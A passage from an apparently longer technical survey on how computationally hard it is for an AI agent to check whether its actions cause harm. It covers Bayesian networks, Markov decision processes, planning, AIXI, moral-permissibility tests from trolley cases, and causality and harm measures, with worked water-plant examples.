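If all 300 clause nodes were connected directly to the harm node, its table would need $2^{300}$ rows, so nobody could write the network down in polynomial time. A chain of "and" nodes avoids this. The first combines clauses 1 and 2, the next adds clause 3, and so on until the last, which is the harm node. A formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses then becomes a network of 699 nodes with fewer than 3,700 table rows in total.

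A small formula, ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_3$), illustrates how the network works. In the water plant, each coin might stand for a valve that the agent can't inspect and that has a 50% chance of being jammed.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | not $x_1$ or $x_3$ | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | true | false | no |
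| true | false | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | true | false | no |
| false | true | true | true | true | yes |
| false | true | false | true | true | yes |
| false | false | true | false | true | no |
| false | false | false | false | true | no |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the probability of harm is 1/2.

It is tempting to look for a shortcut. Each clause on its own is true with probability 3/4, and 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, which is close but wrong. The two clauses share the coin $x_1$, and the value of $x_1$ that helps one hurts the other. An exact method has to keep track of every dependence of this kind, and in a large formula they overlap in all directions. (Where the arrows form a tree, no such overlaps arise and exact calculation is fast.)

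### Possible, probable, and exactly how probable

A check could put three different questions to this network, and they differ in difficulty.

Harm is possible, meaning $P(\text{harm}) > 0$, exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether harm is possible is NP-complete, because one bad outcome is a short proof that it is, and a fast method for deciding would also solve 3-SAT.

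Deciding whether harm is more likely than not is a problem in the class PP, short for "probabilistic polynomial time". A yes-or-no problem is in PP if some fast procedure that flips coins outputs yes more than half the time when the right answer is yes, and at most half the time when it is no. Here the procedure flips the network's coins and checks whether harm occurs. Getting a reliable answer can take a huge number of repetitions, because the probability of harm can be very close to 1/2. In the worked network it is exactly 1/2, so the right answer is no, but one more satisfying assignment would make it yes. With 100 coins, a yes case and a no case can differ by a single outcome in $10^{30}$, and distinguishing them would take on the order of $10^{60}$ repetitions.

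PP contains all of NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) lists the threshold question for Bayesian networks as PP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. This holds for networks in general. In 2021, Akmal and Williams found a fast way to tell whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula, whose clauses have at most three alternatives. The problem becomes hard again if the required fraction shrinks as the formula grows. According to *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016), it is PP-complete to decide whether at least $2^{n/2}$ of the $2^n$ assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula.

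A safety threshold would be much lower than 1/2, perhaps one in a million, but this doesn't make the general question easier. If we add an independent node to any network of this kind, make it true with probability two in a million, and let harm require that node as well, then the probability of harm exceeds one in a million exactly when it exceeded 1/2 before.

Computing the exact probability of harm is a counting problem. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that ask how many solutions there are. Multiplying the exact probability of harm by $2^n$ gives the number of satisfying assignments, so a fast method for computing exact probabilities would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any formula. The counting and threshold problems are about equally hard, because one can find the count by asking a series of threshold questions, each of which halves the remaining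 range. With 50 coins, 51 questions are enough.

For safety checks, the difference between possible and probable harm matters more than the names of the classes. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula that never uses "not", such as ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$), so harm is obviously possible. But Kwisthout and de Campos state in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that the threshold question is PP-hard even for networks with just two layers, one of fair coins and one of "or" nodes. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* proves that it remains PP-complete when every node below the coins is an "and". In an open environment, nearly every action could conceivably lead to harm, so a check that tested only whether harm is possible would reject almost everything, and the check has to solve the harder problem of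 whether harm is probable.

Some algorithms for counting a formula's satisfying assignments work whenever the clauses have some fixed maximum length, so they apply to these networks too. For large enough networks, they compute the exact probability of harm in fewer steps than trying all $2^n$ outcomes, though the number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* reports that two further questions a designer might ask are harder still. The first is whether some setting of the variables that the agent controls would push the probability of harm over the threshold. This question is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer could check quickly if it got instant answers to PP questions. The second is how likely the verdict is to stay the same if the agent first reads some more sensors. The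 agent could use the answer to decide whether to look again before acting. This question is complete for PP$^{\text{PP}}$, where even a machine with instant answers to PP questions would still have to do a second majority count.

### Planning with a table of states

So far the agent has taken one action, with everything afterwards left to chance. An agent that acts repeatedly needs a model of how each action changes the situation in which it takes the next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In the basic version, the agent always knows which state it is in.

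To use this for safety, let $R_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm over the next $k$ steps that the agent can achieve from state $s$ if it acts as carefully as possible. It is 1 in any harmful state. In the other states $R_0(s) = 0$, and each further step follows from the one before:

$$R_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R_{k-1}(s')$$

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the worst the agent could do. Either way, the computation sweeps backwards through the table of states, like the marking procedure for the 15-valve plant. The slowest case is one where any action could lead from any setting to any other. One sweep through the plant's table would then take $32{,}768^2 \times 30$ multiplications, or about $3.2 \times 10^{10}$, and ten sweeps at a billion multiplications a second would take between five and six minutes. If each action has only a few possible results, ten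 sweeps take a few seconds at most.

The problem is in P when the model lists its states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that it is also P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. Their result holds because a decision process can encode a logic circuit. A state where the agent chooses what comes next acts as an "or" gate, because one good option is enough. A state where chance decides acts as an "and" gate, because the agent is certain to succeed only if every option is good. The value of the first state gives the circuit's output. Nobody knows how to evaluate circuits in general without working through them layer by layer, so extra processors can share the work within a sweep, but the sweeps probably still have to run one after another. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that parallel computers can solve the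 problem very fast if no action has a random result.

A problem in P can still be impractical to solve. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that Markov decision problems can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones still lacked quick practical methods.

#### The 2026 linear programming result

Some tasks have no set end. Running a water plant is one. The usual approach is to discount later rewards by powers of $\gamma$, as Golden Handcuffs does, and to find the best total from each state. This is a linear program, which is a problem of making a weighted sum of unknown numbers as small (or large) as possible while obeying constraints that are also weighted sums. There is one unknown $v(s)$ for each state. The task is to minimise the sum of all the $v(s)$ subject to

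$$v(s) \geq r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The smallest numbers that obey all the constraints are the true values of the states. For the 15-valve plant, this program has 32,768 unknowns and 983,040 constraints.

Polynomial-time methods for linear programming have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in 1979, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that their running time is only weakly polynomial. If the input numbers have more digits, each multiplication takes longer, and the method may also need more multiplications. In November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints.

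An agent with a listed model can therefore find an exactly optimal policy in a number of operations that depends only on the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities, the rewards and $\gamma$ have. Yinyu Ye had proved this in 2011 for any $\gamma$ fixed in advance, but designers who care about distant harm would want $\gamma$ close to 1, which makes some methods much slower. The method of repeated sweeps, for example, takes about 690 sweeps to shrink its error a thousandfold at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 69,000 at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

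OpenAI released a related result at the same time, which may matter more for security. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, describes it as a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. These are decision processes in which an opponent with the opposite goal chooses the action in some states. An intruder who can operate some of the plant's valves is such an opponent. Until then, researchers knew of no polynomial-time method for such games in general.

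Neither result helps with compact models. The linear program for the plant with 100 valves has one unknown for each of its $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ settings. A strongly polynomial algorithm takes a number of operations polynomial in the number of settings, and so exponential in the length of the rules. The algorithm removes the dependence on digits, but compact models are hard because they have so many settings.

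### Planning with rules

In 1994 Tom Bylander studied the simplest kind of planning from a compact model, which consists of conditions that are true or false and actions that each need certain conditions and change others. Nothing is random and the agent sees everything. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether the agent could ever flood a basement is the same problem, with the flooded basement as the goal.

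This goes beyond NP partly because the shortest plan can be too long to write down. Suppose valve 1 turns freely, and any other valve turns only when the valve just before it is open and all earlier ones are shut. Starting with every valve shut, the agent needs $2^{100} - 1$ turns to reach the setting where only valve 100 is open. At a billion turns a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. A computer can still use a modest amount of memory to determine whether a plan exists, because it can repeatedly halve the search and reuse the same memory for each half. The problem is PSPACE-hard because such rules can describe any computer with limited memory, with one condition for each bit and one action for each instruction.

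However, a per-step check does not need to detect a harm that lies $10^{30}$ actions away. If the check looks only as many steps ahead as the designers can write out, a harmful plan is a short proof that harm is reachable, and the problem drops to NP-complete. If the lookahead is fixed at ten steps, the problem is in P, since the number of ten-step plans grows only as the tenth power of the number of actions. For the plant with 200 actions, that is still about $10^{23}$ plans, far too many to try one by one.

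Randomness makes planning harder in a different way. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) prove that for some very compact descriptions, no polynomial-time method can find the best policy. Their proof doesn't assume P ≠ NP. When a task can run for exponentially many steps, planning is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, and a 1965 theorem shows that some of those problems lie outside P. The result is weaker for an agent that looks only a short way ahead, because it then faces a limited number of steps.

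### When the agent can't see the whole state

Real agents rarely know their exact state. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations, such as sensor readings, that give incomplete evidence about the state. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has observed. If each step brings one of four readings, ten steps produce over a million possible histories, and a complete plan must include an action for each.

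Here the problem is hard even if the model is a small table. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses can be turned into the following task. A random draw picks one clause, and the agent never learns which. The agent then sets the 100 variables to true or false, one per step. At the end, harm occurs unless the settings satisfy the chosen clause. The state needs to record only which clause was drawn, how many variables the agent has set and whether they already satisfy the clause. That makes about 60,000 states, less than twice as many as in the 15-valve plant.

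An agent that could see the clause would easily avoid harm by making one of its three alternatives true. An agent that can't see the clause is certain to avoid harm only if its settings satisfy all 300 clauses. Deciding whether the agent can be certain therefore means solving the formula, even though the table of states is small. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning without any observations is NP-complete.

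If a coin flip sets every second variable and the agent sees each result, the agent needs a good reply to every possible sequence of flips to be certain of avoiding harm. This makes the problem PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with limited memory by checking one sequence of actions and observations at a time, but there are exponentially many sequences.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an efficient controller for such a process most likely can't exist even if its designers have unlimited time to prepare it, because the controller would need to store the results of that preparation in a reasonable amount of memory. This is a worst-case result about controllers that always act optimally, and a safety check may not require optimal actions.

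Assuming that the agent's later behaviour is fixed makes the check somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, for policies with a short description, calculating the expected total reward of a given policy is complete for PP, and finding the best such policy is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$. These are the same classes as for the threshold question about a network and the search over the agent's settings, respectively. A check that assumes one fixed policy, as Winfield's consequence engine does when it assumes the robot keeps heading for the same point, avoids the search but must still sum over possible futures.

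#### No time limit

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 for deciding whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Their proof builds on an earlier one that turns a computer program into a process with hidden states. In that process, a plan's chance of success exceeds the threshold only if the plan spells out, step by step, a complete, halting run of the program. The process catches any errors in the run through random checks that the agent can't foresee. A method for deciding whether such a plan exists would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

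The theorem also covers tasks in which the agent only has to avoid certain states, which is close to what a safety check tests. But it requires that there be no limit on the number of steps, because for any fixed number a computer can in principle go through all the plans and histories.

#### Several agents

Planning is harder still when several agents share a task and each has its own observations. In 2000 Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman proved that for two or more agents, and a horizon shorter than the number of states, the problem is complete for NEXP. This class resembles NP, except that the proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can solve this problem, even if P equals NP.

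The proof resembles questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. It uses a grid with exponentially many squares and rules about which colours may be adjacent. The process shows each agent the position of one square and asks for its colour. Sometimes both agents get the same square, and sometimes they get neighbouring squares. Neither knows what the other has seen, so they can be sure of giving consistent answers only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid colouring of the entire grid. That colouring is their joint plan, and it is exponentially large. A single agent doesn't have this problem, because it can work out its answer after it hears the question.

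If an agent works in a team and its candidate action is harmless only when its teammates respond sensibly to things it can't observe, an exact check of that action is a problem of this type. If the agents immediately share all their observations, they can be treated as a single agent for this purpose, and the problem drops to PSPACE.

### AIXI

All these results take the model as given. AIXI, the ideal agent from which Ebtekar and Cohen derived Golden Handcuffs, has to find its model as well, by considering every program that might be generating its observations. Leaving the agent's own actions out of the notation, the weight that it gives to a sequence of observations $x$ is

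$$\xi(x) = \sum_{q \,:\, \text{output of } q \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The probability of harm given the history $h$ is the ratio $\xi(h \text{ followed by harm}) / \xi(h \text{ followed by anything})$.

No algorithm can compute this sum in general. Some programs run for a very long time before they produce their next output, others run forever without producing any, and Turing's theorem implies that no method can always distinguish the two. A computer can at best run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when its output appears. This running total approaches the true value from below, but there is no general way to calculate how much is still missing at any point.

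A safety check built on this sum would have no firm number to compare with its threshold. Suppose that after a day of computing, programs with a total weight of 0.01 have predicted harm, programs with a total weight of 0.04 have predicted no harm, and programs with a total weight of 0.05 are still running. The current estimate is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. The final answer will be 60% if all the remaining programs predict harm, 10% if they all predict no harm, and 20% if they never produce anything. Waiting another day may narrow this range, but the check can't determine in advance whether it will. Some programs will always be unfinished, and a check that must never underestimate the risk has to assume that all of them predict harm.

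Hutter also described a computable version, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ units of time per step. It takes about $t \times 2^l$ units of time to choose each action. With a limit of 100 bits, which is too short to usefully describe even a small water plant, the agent would have to run about $10^{30}$ programs before each action.

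## Judging whether a known plan does harm

The calculations so far were hard because the agent had to work out what would happen. Suppose instead that it has a correct model of a world without randomness and a complete plan, such as a list of 40 valve operations. A single simulation then gives the outcome quickly, even if the model is compact. Determining whether the plan does harm is still coNP-complete or harder under several common definitions of doing harm.

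If "harm" only means that the basement ends up flooded, the check can determine this from the simulated outcome. But people often also care whether the agent caused the flood, could have prevented it, or used it to achieve something else. Answering these questions requires comparing the plan with what the agent might have done instead, and there can be an enormous number of alternatives.

### Six moral principles as tests of a plan

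In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) turned six moral principles into exact tests of a plan and studied how hard each test is to compute. They describe the world by facts, such as "valve 12 is open". The agent's actions change these facts, and so do outside events that happen at set times. The designers give every fact and action a value, which is negative if they consider that fact or action morally bad. A fact is harmful if its value is negative, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its facts.

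To find out what would have happened if the agent had skipped an action, the test simulates the plan with a pause in that action's place. If this makes a later action impossible, the agent skips that one too.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Complexity of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions has a negative value | Linear time |
| Do-no-harm | Every harmful fact in the outcome would still be there, whichever of the plan's actions the agent skipped | coNP-complete |
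| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No harmful fact in the outcome is a means to the agent's goal | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets five conditions, including the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles | coNP-complete |
| Utilitarian | The agent could not have reached any state with a higher value | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every harmful fact in the outcome would still be there under any other plan | PSPACE-complete |

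A harmful fact is a means to the goal if the goal would fail without it. The test deletes the fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions, keeps their other effects, and simulates the plan again. The other three conditions of double effect are that the agent's goal includes something good, that it includes nothing bad, and that the outcome's total value is positive.

The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting one come to harm through inaction. It is stricter than do-no-harm, which an agent can always satisfy by doing nothing. Under the Asimovian principle, doing nothing is a violation if some plan would have prevented a harm.

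### The two trolley cases

Lindner and colleagues tried their definitions on two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The survival of the five has a value of 5 and their death −5, while the survival of the one person has a value of 1 and that person's death −1. Pulling the lever has a value of 0 and pushing the man −1. In both cases, the outcome is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the agent acts and 1 − 5 = −4 if it doesn't.

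| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible |

The do-no-instrumental-harm test separates the two cases as many people do intuitively. If we delete the man's death from the effects of pulling the lever, the five still survive, so his death is only a side effect. If we delete it from the effects of the push, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five.

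Under the Asimovian principle, the agent has no permissible option in either case, because doing nothing leads to five deaths the agent could have prevented. A per-step check that used this principle would reject every option and have to rely on its fallback.

The deontological verdict on the push comes directly from the −1 that the designers assigned to pushing. The test runs in linear time because people have already made the moral judgement and written it into the model.

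### Why some principles are harder to test than others

A trolley plan has one action, so a computer can apply all six tests quickly. With longer plans, some tests are harder to compute than others, depending on what each test has to compare the plan with.

The deontological test compares it with nothing. For a plan of 40 actions, it looks up 40 values.

The do-no-harm test compares the plan with all its sub-plans, which are the plans left when the agent skips some of the actions. Since the agent can keep or skip each action, a plan of $n$ actions has $2^n$ sub-plans, including the full plan. If one of them avoids the harm, the list of skipped actions is a short proof that the plan is impermissible, which anyone can check by simulating that sub-plan. This puts the problem in coNP. For do-no-instrumental-harm, the short proof is a list of deleted effects. The remaining conditions of double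 effect take little time to test.

The utilitarian and Asimovian tests compare the plan with every other plan, including ones made of entirely different actions. As with the row of 100 valves in the discussion of planning with rules, the shortest plan that does better may have more steps than anyone could write down, so a better plan can't always serve as a short proof that the original fails the test.

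The PSPACE-hardness proof for the utilitarian test starts from an arbitrary planning problem, such as whether the agent can ever get tank C to fill. It adds two buttons, each worth 1 when pressed, and gives nothing else any value. One button always works, while the other works only once tank C is full. The plan being judged is to press only the button that always works, which scores 1. If the agent can fill tank C, it could have pressed both buttons and scored 2, so the plan is impermissible. If it can't, the plan is permissible. Deciding whether the plan is permissible therefore solves the original planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

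Designers could weaken both principles by comparing the plan only with alternatives that are no longer than the plan. A better alternative would then again be a short proof that the plan violates the principle, so both problems would drop to coNP.

### The do-no-harm proof on a small formula

To show that the do-no-harm test is coNP-hard, Lindner and colleagues convert a 3-SAT formula into a plan. Take the formula ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$), which is true if exactly one of the variables is true. In the water plant, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two valves that start shut, with "true" meaning open. The basement is under water from the start, and this is the only fact with a negative value. The plan has six actions, in this order:

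- $V_1$ opens valve 1, and $V_2$ opens valve 2.
- $C_1$ turns on a light if the first clause is true, and $C_2$ turns on another light if the second clause is true.
- $G$ starts a pump, which drains the basement if both lights are on.
- $B$ floods the basement.

The full plan ends with a flooded basement. It is impermissible if skipping some of the actions would have left the basement dry.

| Actions skipped | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First light | Second light | Basement at the end |
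|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | true | on | off | flooded |
| $B$ | true | true | on | off | flooded |
| $B$ and $V_1$ | false | true | on | on | dry |
| $B$ and $V_2$ | true | false | on | on | dry |
| $B$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ | false | false | off | on | flooded |

The basement ends up dry only if the agent skips $B$ and the pump drains it, which requires both lights. Keeping $V_1$ makes $x_1$ true and skipping it makes $x_1$ false, so each choice of which $V$ actions to skip assigns true or false to every variable. Skipping a $C$ action or $G$ never helps, because the pump then can't drain the basement. The plan is therefore impermissible exactly when the formula has a solution. Adding the clauses ($x_1$ or not $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_2$) would make the formula unsolvable, and the corresponding plan would be permissible.

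The same construction turns a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses into a plan of 402 actions. A fast do-no-harm test would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The published proof mistakenly has $G$ set the basement variable to "flooded" instead of "dry". The basement would then be flooded in every sub-plan, so the plan would be permissible whatever the formula. An earlier workshop version has the same error. The theorem holds if $G$ sets the variable to "dry", as in the example above.

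#### Would a simpler test do?

One might object that this plan does no harm in any ordinary sense, because the basement was already flooded and would have stayed flooded if the agent had done nothing. Comparing a plan only with doing nothing is easy, because it takes two simulations.

Lindner and colleagues chose the stricter definition because some plans remove a harm and then bring it back. If an agent drains the flooded basement and later floods it again, most people would say the agent caused the second flood. But a test that compares the outcome with doing nothing would pass this plan, because the basement ends up no worse than the agent found it.

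It would also be easy to simulate the plan with a different action left out each time, which takes 40 simulations for a plan of 40 actions. This would catch the agent that drains the basement and floods it again, but not the plan in the table, where leaving out any single action still leaves the basement flooded. Whether that matters is both a moral and a technical question, since this fast test is enough for a designer who blames the agent only for harms it could have avoided by leaving out one action.

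### What the test costs in practice

A plan of 40 actions has $2^{40}$ sub-plans, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. Simulating all of them at a million a second would take 13 days.

In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) ran the do-no-harm test on a modified version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. In this version, the player can kill a cat by moving onto its square or pushing a crate onto it, and a crate left on the railway track makes a train crash. An ordinary planner solved the four test puzzles in 5 to 8 moves, but each solution killed the cat or crashed the train. The permissible solutions took 9 to 22 moves.

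Two of the puzzles had permissible solutions of 22 moves, each with 4,194,304 sub-plans. A planner that applied the test only to finished plans solved one in under a second and the other in about 14 minutes. The slow puzzle differed only in having an extra train crash that the player couldn't prevent. In the fast puzzle, the permissible solution led to no harm, so the test could approve it immediately. In the slow one, the outcome always included the crash, so the test had to check every sub-plan to confirm that none would have avoided it. Three of the five planners with a moral test failed to solve the slow puzzle within an hour.

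Rejecting plans took far less time. The same planner examined more than 4,600 finished plans in the slow puzzle, and nearly all failed almost at once because the test began with the empty plan, in which the cat survives. One would expect this pattern from a coNP problem, where a "no" has a short proof but a "yes" may require an exhaustive search. For an agent, this means the test takes longest on permissible plans.

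In the slow puzzle, the planner went through roughly 5,000 sub-plans a second. At that rate, going through every sub-plan of a 40-action plan would take about seven years, so the 13-day estimate is optimistic for software of this kind.

However, many sub-plans lead to the same state, and Benninger suggests merging those that do. With a listed model, merging solves the problem completely. The test goes through the plan one action at a time and keeps a list of the states the agent could have reached by skipping some of the actions so far. For the plant with 15 valves, this list never has more than 32,768 entries, so testing a plan of 40 actions takes at most about 1.3 million single-action simulations, or just over a second at a million simulations per second. As in planning, the problem is hard only for compact models, where the list can grow exponentially.

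The way designers write the model can also change the verdict. In the Sokoban model, each move specified its starting square. If the test skipped one move, the player was on the wrong square for the next, so the test dropped that move too. It could therefore miss a sub-plan that would have prevented a crash, and so approve a harmful plan. Benninger fixed this by rewriting the moves in the form "go right", but the planner's preparation time for one tiny puzzle rose from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

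### Did the agent cause the harm?

The do-no-harm test relies on the but-for test from law, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test fails when another cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose the agent floods the basement at noon, and at one o'clock a pipe bursts that would have flooded it anyway. The basement would be under water that evening whether or not the agent acted, so under the but-for test the agent did not cause the harm.

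Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl developed treats Suzy's throw as the cause. In the 2015 version, an event $X$ is a cause of an outcome if

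1. both of them happened,
2. the outcome would not have happened without $X$ if certain other things had stayed as they actually were, and
3. no smaller part of $X$ is enough to satisfy the second condition.

In the example, Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause. Whichever actual facts we hold fixed, the bottle still breaks without his throw, because Suzy's rock hit it. By the same reasoning, the agent is responsible for the noon flood, since the water from the pipe did not actually cause it.

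The difficulty is choosing what to hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, and the proof works much like the one for do-no-harm. Imagine a master switch that opens 100 valves when it is on. The switch is off, so the valves are all shut. A tank fills only if the switch is on and the positions of the valves satisfy some formula. To decide whether the tank is empty because the switch is off, we may hold any selection of the valves shut, as they actually are, and imagine turning the switch on, which opens the others. The tank fills if the resulting positions satisfy the formula, so the switch being off is a cause if and only if the formula has a solution.

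The third condition matters when several events produce an outcome together. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company's dumping is a cause. If 80 kg is enough, only A's is. If 50 kg is enough, neither is a cause individually, but the two together are. Confirming that a combination is a cause requires showing that it satisfies the second condition, which is an NP question, and that no smaller part of it does, which is a coNP question. Problems that combine one question of each kind form the class DP, and this one is DP-complete.

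#### How the definition changes the difficulty

The earlier versions of the definition were harder to compute. They let us imagine other things being different, for instance that Billy never threw. To keep this from producing absurd causes, they added a condition that had to hold for every selection from a set of other variables. A method therefore has to search for a suitable change and, for each candidate, search again for a selection that breaks the condition. This puts the problem in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which lies between NP and PSPACE and is like NP except that whoever checks the proof gets instant answers to NP questions.

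*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) showed that even Halpern and Pearl's small 2005 correction to their definition of causality changed its complexity. Deciding causality under the corrected definition is complete for $D_2^P$, which combines a $\Sigma_2^P$ question with a $\Pi_2^P$ question, as DP combines NP and coNP. Halpern's 2015 version is easier to compute and also gives the expected answers in the standard examples, so a definition that is harder to compute isn't always better.

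#### How much harm, and how much responsibility

A check may need a number instead of a yes or no, for example to choose the least harmful of several options. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, build such a measure on the 2015 definition of causation. Each outcome has a utility, and the designers set a default utility $d$ as the standard for comparison. If the action caused outcome $o$ when another action would have led to $o'$, the amount of harm is

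$$\max\bigl(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\bigr).$$

If there are several such alternatives, the largest value counts. Suppose a worker's default utility is 10, the agent's action leaves the worker at 4, and another action would have led to 12. The harm is 10 − 4 = 6, because failing to raise someone above the default doesn't count as harm.

Deciding whether an action harms someone is DP-complete under this definition. Finding the amount of harm is only slightly harder. A computer can list the possible amounts in order and repeatedly check whether the harm is at least the middle remaining one, so ten checks are enough for 1,000 possible amounts. Each check is about as hard as an NP problem. Beckers and colleagues prove that finding the amount is complete for FP$^{\text{NP}[\log n]}$, the class of calculations that run in polynomial time when given instant answers to about $\log n$ NP problems.

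Hana Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of responsibility, which is $1/(k+1)$ if $k$ other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If a committee votes 11–0, five votes must change before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. According to *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, calculating this degree under the original definition of causation is also FP$^{\text{NP}[\log n]}$-complete if every variable has two values. In general models, these become $\Sigma_2^P$ questions. Some special cases are easy enough for practical use.

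The computation time depends heavily on the size of the causal model. With 20 two-valued variables, there are about a million sets of variables to hold fixed, which a computer can try in about a second. With 100 variables, there are about $10^{30}$ sets.

Researchers also disagree on what an ideal calculation should return. Beckers and colleagues discuss two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. By their definition of harm, the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%. By a rival definition from Richens, Beard and Thompson, the figures are 0% and 10%, and faster computers can't determine which definition a medical agent should use.

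### Side effects and power

Some proposed checks avoid questions of blame by penalising an action for its side effects in general, or for giving the agent too much power over its own future. The theorems about permissibility and causation don't cover these penalties, but short reductions of the same kind show that computing a penalty exactly from a compact model can be hard.

One way to measure side effects is to count the states the agent could have reached before the action but not afterwards. Even checking whether the agent could still return the plant to its present setting is a planning problem, and so PSPACE-complete. If the designers allow only return trips short enough to write down, the problem is in NP.

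Empowerment is a well-known measure of an agent's power. In a world without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about in a given number of steps. Suppose the agent sets 100 switches, after which an automatic reset turns them all off and lights a lamp if their settings satisfied a certain 3-SAT formula. If the formula has a solution, the agent can bring about two final states, lamp on and lamp off, so its empowerment is $\log 2$. If the formula has no solution, only one final state is possible, so its empowerment is 0. Deciding whether an agent's empowerment is greater than zero is therefore NP-hard.

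Dima and colleagues proposed a disordering potential, which without randomness is the logarithm of the number of action sequences open to the agent. Computing it exactly is at least as hard as calculating an exact probability of harm. Suppose the agent has two possible actions after the reset if the lamp is on, and only one if it is off. The number of sequences is then $2^{100}$ plus the number of solutions to the formula, so we could use the exact potential to calculate the number of solutions, which is the same #P counting problem.

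These arguments set a lower bound on the worst-case difficulty of computing exact values, but they don't identify the complexity class. They have limited force against designs that can tolerate errors in their safety scores, such as the one by Dima and colleagues.

### Rules, outcomes and running cost

The results for the six principles suggest that rules about actions are much easier to apply than principles about outcomes. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) tested this with a small simulation in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*. They noted that earlier estimates conflicted, since C. J. Reynolds had estimated in 2005 that applying either kind of ethics takes exponential time.

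Their simulated agents faced ten situations again and again, for 300 decisions in total. Each possible action had a fixed consequence with a random value between −40 and 40, which the agent could learn only by trying the action. The researchers compared three algorithms by the number of steps that each took to reach a decision:

- ConsExplore tries every action in a situation once. After that, it compares all the recorded values each time and takes the best action.
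- ConsExploit takes the first action it knows to have a positive value, and tries something new only if it has not yet found one.
- ConsExploreDeo explores like ConsExplore, but then stores the best action as a rule for that situation and follows the rule from then on.

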